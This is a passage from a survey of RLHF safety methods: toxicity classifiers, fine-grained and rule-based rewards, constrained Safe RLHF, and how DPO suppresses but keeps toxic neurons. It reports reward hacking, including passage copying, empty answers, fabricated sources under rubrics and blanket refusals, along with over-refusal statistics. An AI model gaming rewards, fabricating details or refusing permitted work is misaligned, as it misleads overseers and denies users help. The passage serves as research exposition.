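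The 10% threshold for refusing is correct if a harmful answer is in fact nine times as bad as a harmless answer is good. Refusal becomes reward hacking when the reward model exaggerates that harm or undervalues ordinary help. Changing the weights given to harm and help reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A model that recognizes harmful requests more accurately can reduce both.

The right threshold also varies between products. Ouyang and colleagues note that applications carry different levels of risk, so developers will probably want to set what a model refuses when they use it, rather than fix it during training. For instance, a toxic sentence that would be harmful in a customer service chat could help someone build a toxicity detector.

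A separate detector is another way to handle harmful requests. Bai and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt lay from its activity on ordinary requests for help. Without any examples of harmful prompts, their best detector ranked a random red-teaming prompt as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten examples, this rose to 94%. A developer could adjust such a detector without retraining the model. But in its basic form it detects unusual requests, some of which are harmless.

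### When the classifier becomes the target

Developers can also reduce toxicity by training a model directly to lower a classifier's toxicity score, without asking people to compare answers. The classifier is then a proxy reward, and the model can exploit its mistakes. Even in models not trained this way, the imaginary thank-you messages that Askell and colleagues noticed lowered toxicity scores but did not make the rest of the text more civil.

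Welbl and colleagues tested several ways of reducing toxicity in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). These methods effectively lowered automatic toxicity scores, but the scores did not match what people perceived as toxic. The best models scored so low that they had little room left to improve. The researchers couldn't tell whether further optimization would make text less toxic to human readers or only worsen the side effects.

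A hypothetical example shows how a classifier's toxicity count can fall to zero while toxic text remains. Out of 100 continuations, ten are toxic, eight openly and two in veiled language. The classifier flags the eight open insults and two harmless sentences that mention a minority group, so its total of ten happens to be correct. If a developer then eliminates everything the classifier flags, the count falls to zero, but the two veiled toxic continuations remain and the two harmless ones are gone. Further optimization against this classifier can't fix either problem.

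This may be why Perspective's scores agreed with human labelers' ratings of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used Perspective to measure toxicity but didn't train on its scores, so their model got no reward for exploiting the classifier's blind spots. The scores could have been misleading if they had been used as the reward.

Classifier errors don't affect everyone equally. Welbl and colleagues found that bias in toxicity classifiers carried over into the language models. Suppose a classifier scores harmless text in a minority dialect 0.2 points higher for toxicity than equivalent text in the majority dialect, and the reward is the negative of that score. Under exponential tilting, the odds of the minority dialect relative to the majority one fall by a factor of about 7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 55 with $\beta = 0.05$. The tuned model would almost stop writing in the minority dialect.

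In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues reported that detoxification made language models less fluent in minority dialects. Ouyang and colleagues cite that study and attribute such losses to prejudicial correlations in the training data. If a dialect or the name of a group often appears in text that annotators labeled as toxic, a classifier can learn to treat the dialect or name as a sign of toxicity. An average toxicity score won't reveal the loss of fluency, because a model that avoids the dialect altogether will score very well.

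Bai and colleagues found a related error in a classifier that scored sentiment rather than toxicity. Preference training made their models write more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but text about atheists still scored low. This was probably because the classifier gave near-zero scores to sentences such as one that described an atheist as skeptical of religious dogma and guided by reason and observation. Bai and colleagues considered that score questionable and couldn't say whether bias between groups had changed.

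Some more recent evaluations replace the classifier with a language model that grades text according to written instructions. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to judge toxicity in four models released in 2023 and 2024. They rejected Perspective partly because it is an outside service whose scoring can change between versions, but the same is true of Claude Haiku.

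Claude Haiku was also one of the four models tested, and the only one that was not openly available. Srikantha and colleagues report clear differences between open and closed models, especially in toxicity and truthfulness. For toxicity, their design can't separate a real difference from a judge's bias toward its own style of answer. A second judge from another developer, or human ratings of a sample, would help tell them apart.

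## Training experiments with more detailed feedback than one overall preference

A preference records which answer a person liked better, but not why. If a ten-sentence answer loses a comparison because its seventh sentence is false or rude, the data show only that the answer lost. PPO then applies one low score to all ten sentences, which makes the nine good ones less likely along with the bad one. Training can still isolate the bad sentence, but only over many answers in which the same good sentences appear without it.

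A single score also lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. If a rewritten answer gains 0.5 points for smoother style and loses 0.3 points for an invented detail, its score rises by 0.2, so training favors it.

Fine-grained feedback marks where an answer goes wrong, what kind of error it contains, or both. Separate scores for truth and style let developers give truth more weight. But most methods add the scores together, so a large enough gain in style can still outweigh a false statement.

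### A toxicity reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested what happens when the reward only shows where the problem is. They trained GPT-2 to continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective's toxicity score as the reward. In the ordinary version, the model received 1 minus the score of the whole text once it had finished. In the fine-grained version, it received a reward after each sentence:

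$$R_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence and $P$ is Perspective's score for the text up to that point. A sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward. The scores in this example are invented, and the empty text scores 0.

| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| He missed the train again. | 0.05 | −0.05 |
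| He is a worthless idiot. | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| His sister drove him to work. | 0.55 | +0.15 |

The ordinary reward for this text would be 0.45, which doesn't show which sentence was at fault. The three sentence rewards add up to −0.55, exactly 1 less. The difference is always 1 because every score except the last is added once and subtracted once. Both versions therefore rank finished texts in the same order, and a text that exploits errors in Perspective's scoring ranks equally high under either. The last sentence also earns a reward because it dilutes the insult.

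The fine-grained version still worked better. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among four continuations, then averaged these scores across prompts. As a rough guide to fluency, they also measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger language model. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer a model's choice of words as it generates text.

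| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence rewards. Some of the advantage may come from a weaker KL penalty, since Wu and colleagues found that a higher penalty left toxicity higher. They had tuned the two versions separately to reach similar fluency, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for the sentence rewards and 0.3 for the whole-text reward. But a weaker penalty should also have made the text less fluent, and the text was more fluent with sentence rewards.

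Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score, and no readers rated the results. The experiment therefore shows that sentence-level rewards lower Perspective's score more efficiently, but readers might not find the text equally improved.

### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

In their other experiment, Wu and colleagues distinguished types of error as well as locating them. A model received a question and Wikipedia passages containing the answer, and had to write a few sentences in response. The dataset had 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small Google model, on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions, then had workers mark errors in its answers to the rest.

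Three reward models learned from these marks. One checked each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checked each sentence for facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. Both gave +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. A third scored the whole answer for completeness. The reward for the token at position $t$ was

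$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_j w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T_j^k] \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T_j^k]$ equals 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the KL penalty for token $a_t$, given the preceding text $s_t$. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

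For comparison, the researchers trained a single reward model on the same workers' ordinary preferences between answers. The table shows results on the test questions, as scored by the three fine-grained reward models.

| Training | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
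| One preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores favor the fine-grained policy because it was trained against the models that produced them. But workers who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors in its answers than in the other two policies' answers. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

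The workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%. In a sample of 200, that is 61 wins against 49, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The detailed rewards therefore improved factual accuracy and completeness more clearly than they improved overall preference.

The preference reward was also a weak baseline, because its reward model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for InstructGPT's. Training on it still reduced factual errors, which fits the earlier finding that preference training improves accuracy when the rater and the reward model are both given the evidence.

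### One reward paying for another

Separate rewards did not stop relevance from paying for falsehood. Consider adding a sentence that consists of one relevant sub-sentence, and let $p$ be the chance that the factual reward model accepts it. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, the expected reward for the sentence is

$$0.3 + 0.5\,p - 0.5\,(1-p) = p - 0.2$$

Adding the sentence raises the expected total reward whenever $p$ is above 20%. If the sentence has two relevant sub-sentences, its expected reward is $p + 0.1$, which is positive even if the factual reward model is certain to reject it.

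The policy exploited this only slightly. The relevance model rejected about half of all sub-sentences, so extra text added little reward on average, and answers on the development questions became only 5% longer. By removing one reward model at a time, Wu and colleagues showed that competition between the rewards restrained the policy.

| Rewards used | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
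|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factual reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. This is a fairly clear case of reward hacking, and it happened with two detailed rewards still in place.

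In the run without the factual reward, the policy answered directly without drawing on the passages, and the share of sentences with factual errors rose from 26.5% to 36.0%. No reward in this run favored falsehood, but none penalized the policy for gaining relevance by dropping the material that had kept its answers accurate. Because the policy was not trained against the factual reward model, it had no incentive to exploit that model's mistakes, which makes the measurement more trustworthy.

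Changing the weights had milder effects. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, average length rose from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%. The share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 64% to 43%. The longer answers were more accurate because they stayed close to the passages. In biographies written from memory, additional details tend to be doubtful, so the same weights could have the opposite effect.

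Training may also have favored copying more than it should have. The factual reward model's mistakes were often on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of repeating it, and a policy can avoid being penalized for correct paraphrases by copying the passage.

### Rules judged one at a time

Another way to get more detailed feedback is to list the requirements for a good answer and ask raters about each one separately. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules, including bans on threats, stereotypes, financial advice and claims to have feelings.

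Raters compared replies, but they also received one rule at a time and tried to make the model break it. A rule model learned from their verdicts to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule. The reward for reinforcement learning was the sum of a preference score and the average rule score.

Training on the preference score alone made the replies much more popular with raters, but also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule scores and hostile conversations to training reversed the increase in rule-breaking. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters still preferred the final system to the untrained versions.

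Specific rules also made judgments more consistent. Two raters judged each conversation, and Glaese and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 when the researchers combined verdicts on specific rules and 0.37 when they asked only whether the conversation was harmful. A classifier that received the rules ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on a single harm label. The two classifiers also differed in how they produced their output, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

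The method did not make Sparrow more resistant to breaking the rules that mattered most for toxicity, those against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, or the rules against medical and legal advice. To protect the raters' well-being, the researchers had collected less data for these rules. They also suspected that many people who supplied preferences had never seen the rules and sometimes chose replies that broke them.

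A list of rules can only cover the harms its writers thought of. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to look for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms outside the rules, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. Training also made the model less likely to respond that it didn't know the answer to ambiguous questions about social groups, and when it did give an answer, it tended to follow the stereotype.

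Popularity could still outweigh a broken rule. When Sparrow chose the best of several replies, it scored each one as

$$\sigma(R - \bar R)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $R$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar R$ is the average preference score and $q_i$ is the estimated chance that the reply follows rule $i$. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest. The second factor is then $0.01^{1/23}$, or 0.82, so a nearly certain violation costs only 18% of the score. A preference score 0.45 points above average makes up for it.

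### Principles and rules applied by a model

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so Anthropic had a model judge harmlessness instead. In *Constitutional AI*, the model applied a short list of written principles to produce training data, including the comparisons for a reward model, without any human labels of harm. One aim was to encourage the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests, rather than give the evasive refusals that Bai and colleagues had encountered. Anthropic could also change the principles without a new round of human labeling.

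The principles make the standard explicit but do not necessarily make the reward more detailed, because the reward model still learns from overall choices between answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model great freedom to decide what counts as harmful.

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, divided the judgment into simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer apologizes, refuses, criticizes the user or contains forbidden content. A large language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true of an answer. The total reward was

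$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ came from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated good and bad answers to about 6,700 prompts and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers as their written policy required. There were only about 20 weights for each type of response, so this took minutes on a laptop. People labeled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

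The team compared this reward with one trained on human safety ratings. Team members then judged the policies' answers without knowing which policy had produced each answer.

| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

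The combined score treats an unsafe answer and an unnecessary refusal as roughly equally bad. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the policy trained on human ratings is better when an unsafe answer is considered more than about 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. The rule-based rewards mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, but they also led to a few more unsafe answers.

An earlier version of the human-rated reward model had done much worse, and the policy trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The raters' instructions were detailed, but only about a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal that raters had marked down, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up just 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the reward model by adding bad refusals to the comparisons.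 A rule that directly penalizes refusing a harmless request avoids this problem, because the penalty doesn't depend on which examples the raters saw.

However, the rules need a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests.

### Gaming a rubric

The rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026 extend this approach beyond safety. A model grades an answer against a written list of criteria, and the grades add up to the reward. Mu and colleagues had warned that such lists are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, than for refusals.

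Suppose a rubric for a history question gives one point each for answering the question, naming a source, giving a date, stating a limitation and being clear. An honest answer without a source or date earns 3 points, while one that invents both earns 5 unless the grader checks that the source exists and supports the date. Splitting the grade into five parts increases the reward for fabrication here, because each invented detail earns a separate point.

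Sahoo and Shenk's legal score, which had separate parts for citations, jargon and length, was a simple example of this. Written instructions can also contain the wrong priorities. For example, WildBench's grading scale places a fair answer with some hallucinations above one that doesn't help.

### A limit on harm

To prevent helpfulness from paying for harm, a developer can set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model $r$ on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ on judgments of harm. The policy $\pi$ should then solve

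$$\max_\pi\; E[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest average cost the developer accepts. A KL penalty again keeps the policy near the starting model.

The cost model differs from an ordinary reward model in having a meaningful zero point. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, raters say which of two answers is safer and also label each one as safe or unsafe. The cost model's loss is

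$$-E\big[\log\sigma(c_h - c_l) + \log\sigma(s_h c_h) + \log\sigma(s_l c_l)\big]$$

where $c_h$ and $c_l$ are the costs of the more and the less harmful answer, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. If both answers in a pair are unsafe, the data now record that, whereas a plain preference would only mark one of them as better.

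Training handles the limit with a Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = E\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

The policy maximizes this expression, while the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ rises when average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. $\lambda$ sets how many points of helpfulness are needed to offset one point of harm. If an answer is 1 point more helpful than another and 0.6 points more harmful, its total is 0.4 higher at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.2 lower at $\lambda = 2$. Training keeps raising $\lambda$ until the policy meets the limit, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right value in advance, as they would with fixed weights.

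*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adapts the method to models that also process images, gives a rule for updating the price:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

$J_C$ is a running estimate of average cost, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. If the cost limit is zero, $\lambda_k = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the average cost is 0.5, then $\lambda$ rises by about 5% in one step.

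The limit applies only to the average, so many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that address this weakness by requiring high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

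*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the method made Alpaca-7B, an open model, give less harmful answers to hostile prompts, as scored by a fixed cost model. The cost model is a proxy for harm, so a policy can meet the cost limit by finding harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

### Feedback in the form of corrections

A correction shows where an answer is wrong and what should replace the error. RLHF-V (2023) uses corrections to train models that describe images. People correct the hallucinated segments of a description, and the original and corrected versions form a preference pair.

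Pairs made of an answer and its corrected version suit DPO well. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens before the first correction are the same in both versions, so their terms cancel in DPO's loss. If the model described a dog that isn't in the picture, the loss depends mostly on the words about the dog. The answers in an ordinary pair might also differ in length, tone and structure, and the loss would depend on those differences too.

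*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains more detailed feedback from ordinary preference pairs, with no additional labels. Their reward model outputs text instead of a number. It learns to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one and to leave the preferred answer unchanged.

In reinforcement learning, each token earns 1 point until the policy's answer first differs from the reward model's version. From then on, a token earns −1 if the reward model would have written something else in its place, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes "Mozart was born in Vienna in 1756" and the reward model would have written "Salzburg" instead of "Vienna". If each word is one token, the first four words earn 1 point each, "Vienna" earns −1, and the last two words earn 0.

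Zhou and colleagues tested this on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged it better than PPO with an ordinary reward model in 76.9% of comparisons on average. It also reduced two common forms of reward hacking. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize dialogues, ordinary PPO increased the length of its summaries from 147 to 162, while the new reward increased it only to 149. In safety training, the same model learned to refuse under ordinary PPO, and its helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57. With the new reward, the score fell only to −4.14, and GPT-4 also judged the answers safer.

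Giving the model only the sum of the token rewards helps to separate the effect of the new kind of reward model from the effect of rewarding tokens individually. For dialogue summaries, the sum worked almost as well as separate token rewards, so most of the gain came from the new reward model. For safety, the helpfulness score fell to −9.16 with the sum alone, which suggests that rewarding tokens individually prevented blanket refusals.

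The policy could also exploit token rewards. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative scores, the smaller model wrote nothing 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86% of the time. An empty answer contains no mistakes, so it earns 0, while the sentence about Mozart would earn −1.

The full version can misjudge factual text because it penalizes any departure from the reward model's wording. "Mozart came from Salzburg" could lose points even though it is true. If the reward model would have written "Vienna" instead, the full version rewards the policy for making the same error.

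### Accurate reward models that trained worse policies

Making reward models more accurate may not improve the policies trained with detailed rewards. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They used the question-answering data from Wu and colleagues and saved the relevance, factual and completeness reward models at many stages of training. They then trained T5 models of three sizes against these versions.

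The reward models in the experiment covered a narrow range of accuracy, and even the most accurate were fairly poor. The factual reward models were right between 64% and 77% of the time, and the relevance models between 49% and 69%. About 68% of the labeled sentences in Wu and colleagues' training data had no factual error, so a model that approved every sentence would have been right about that often.

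The measurement of the policies is also doubtful. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78%, scored the answers, and no people rated them. Chance may also play a part. Each task had many intermediate versions and only one most accurate version, so random variation between runs would tend to make an intermediate version the winner.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, in which a reward model learns peculiarities of its training data. The theory of reward hacking offers another possible reason. Suppose a factual reward model gives 1 point to each sentence it judges true and −1 to each it judges false, and misjudges 30% of sentences of every kind. A true sentence then scores $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average and a false one −0.4, so the policy still scores higher by telling the truth. Suppose another reward model is wrong only about invented dates, which it always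 accepts and which make up 10% of the test sentences. It is 90% accurate, but a policy can get the maximum score by filling its answers with invented dates. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in something the policy can easily produce.

### Cost, disagreement and what raters can check

Wu and colleagues say that detailed labels cost no more than preference labels. A worker took about 6 minutes per question for either task and earned an average of $1.65. But workers compared four answers in the preference task, while in the detailed task they marked errors in only one answer and rewrote it. Detailed feedback therefore took about four times as long per answer. Writing a full answer took even longer, about 15 minutes.

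Two workers who marked the same answers often disagreed about where an error began and ended. They agreed much more about whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%) or a sub-sentence was irrelevant (83%), so the reward models scored sentences and sub-sentences instead of exact phrases. These figures come from a favorable setting, in which Wu and colleagues selected 15 workers after reviewing about 70 trial submissions, monitored their work throughout, and gave them the relevant passages and a human-written answer.

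Detailed instructions don't remove raters' own habits either. For people at risk of self-harm, some of Mu and colleagues' raters favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

A more detailed feedback form also doesn't make errors easier to spot. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a list of specific error types but still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

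Sparrow's developers tried to make this checking easier by showing raters the web excerpt behind each factual claim. Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by the excerpt. A supported answer can still be false if the excerpt is wrong, so the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers in those conversations true or mostly true, and noted that anyone trying to find false answers could easily do so.

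## What preference training changes inside a model that stops producing toxic text

A model whose toxicity score falls during training may have lost the ability to write toxic text, or it may still have the ability and rarely use it. InstructGPT wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be offensive, which suggested that the ability remains. Researchers have since looked for more direct evidence by comparing the insides of models before and after preference training. Most of this work has used DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

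### Neurons and probes

For each token, a language model keeps a running state, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the list has 1,024 numbers. Each layer in turn adds to this state, and the final version determines the probability of each possible next token.

Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which it writes into the running state. If the state is $x$, the neurons in one layer together add

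$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers.

Every word in the vocabulary also has a vector, $e_w$. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the final state multiplies the odds of word $w$, relative to a word that the neuron doesn't affect, by $e^{m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)}$. Suppose $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 3 for some swear word. An activation of 1 then multiplies its odds by about 20, while an activation of 0.1 multiplies them by only about 1.35. A model can therefore stop swearing without any change to the vector that promotes the swear word.

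To find such vectors, researchers use a linear probe, a classifier that estimates whether the text is toxic from a weighted sum of the numbers in the running state. The probe's weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors, so they can look for neurons whose value vectors point the same way.

### Toxic vectors that training left in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe on a public collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted recognizable groups of words, such as swear words, insults to someone's intelligence or sexual terms.

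The researchers then built 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. For each prompt, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxic text. No person compared the two. DPO training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

The table gives average Perspective scores on 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke extremely toxic text. The perplexity figures are for Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

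| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| With one toxic value vector subtracted from the final state | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| With the probe's direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO and a change to a few neurons | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO more than halved the toxicity score but barely changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The neurons that write the toxic vectors had become much less active, however. The running state had shifted away from the region that activates them.

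The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on any given prompt, meaning their activation is slightly negative, not zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training moves its value vector, the neuron's contribution to the running state moves a tenth as far in the opposite direction. Each change has almost no effect, but thousands can add up to a noticeable shift. Lee and colleagues suspect that training makes small changes to many neurons because it penalizes drifting from the starting model, though they didn't test this.

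If the toxic vectors are intact but inactive, they should be easy to reactivate. The researchers confirmed this by changing a handful of the model's roughly 98,000 neurons, without retraining. Toxicity returned to its original level, and perplexity stayed the same.

### Many small shifts

The experiment shows that toxic neurons can bring toxicity back, but not that reducing their activity lowered it in the first place. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether it did in GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same preference pairs. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author.

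Activation patching can test whether chosen neurons explain the effect of DPO. It sets those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and leaves everything else alone. If the neurons explain the effect, toxicity should fall about as far as it did after training. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe produced only 2 to 24% of that drop, depending on the model.

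The rest of the drop came from shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the running state less towards toxicity than before, while the others pushed it more that way, partly cancelling the effect. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Among these neurons, activations fell in those whose vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away from it.

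In Llama 3.1, each group contained about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2, 90% of them had negative activations. The researchers patched one group after another, and the table shows the resulting fall in toxicity as a percentage of the fall from DPO.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
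| Plus away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus away from toxicity, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Some figures exceed 100% because patching leaves out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. Each group's contribution isn't fixed, since neurons interact and patching the groups in a different order could give different increases. In Mistral, for example, patching the 256 most toxic neurons achieved 16% of the drop, but patching the whole first group of about 70,000 neurons achieved only 2%.

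The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, so they predictably reproduce most of the effect. The finding that no small set of neurons does so is more informative. Patching also damaged ordinary text more than DPO did. In all four models, the patched model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones.

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without any training. They took the 55% of neurons best aligned with or against the probe's direction, then lowered activations by 1% for neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised them by 1% for those whose vectors point away. This gave the same toxicity score as DPO in Llama and a lower one in the other three models. In Mistral, for instance, toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 after DPO. But the overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from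 0.221 to 0.202, while DPO left it at 0.223.

Both studies found that the toxic vectors survive training almost unchanged. Their findings on toxic neurons are also compatible, because reactivating a few of these neurons can be enough to restore toxic text even if suppressing them accounts for little of the original reduction in toxicity. The later study implies that avoiding toxic text depends on a balance across the whole network, and warns that small disturbances almost anywhere might upset it.

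### English training pairs and 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO to train several multilingual models on the same English pairs, then tested them in 17 languages. If DPO taught a model only to avoid particular English words, it should do little to reduce toxicity in Korean or Spanish. The models continued about 1,000 toxic prompts 25 times each, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

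| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their trainable parameters to save computing, rather than because of their size. The two smallest models had all their weights trained. In every case, the text also became less predictable to a separate language model, which suggests some loss of fluency.

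This appears to happen because the models use many of the same neurons for toxic text in different languages. In mGPT, Li and colleagues took the 100 value vectors closest to an English toxicity probe and kept the 36 whose neurons were active on English prompts. Some of these vectors promoted words for the same idea in several languages at once, such as words for sex in English, Spanish, German and Russian. The neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages before DPO, and their activations fell in all 17 languages afterwards.

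The probe was worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones than its 94% accuracy suggests. About 90% of the comments in its training set were harmless, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have been nearly as accurate. On separate test comments, the probe scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 86% of the time.

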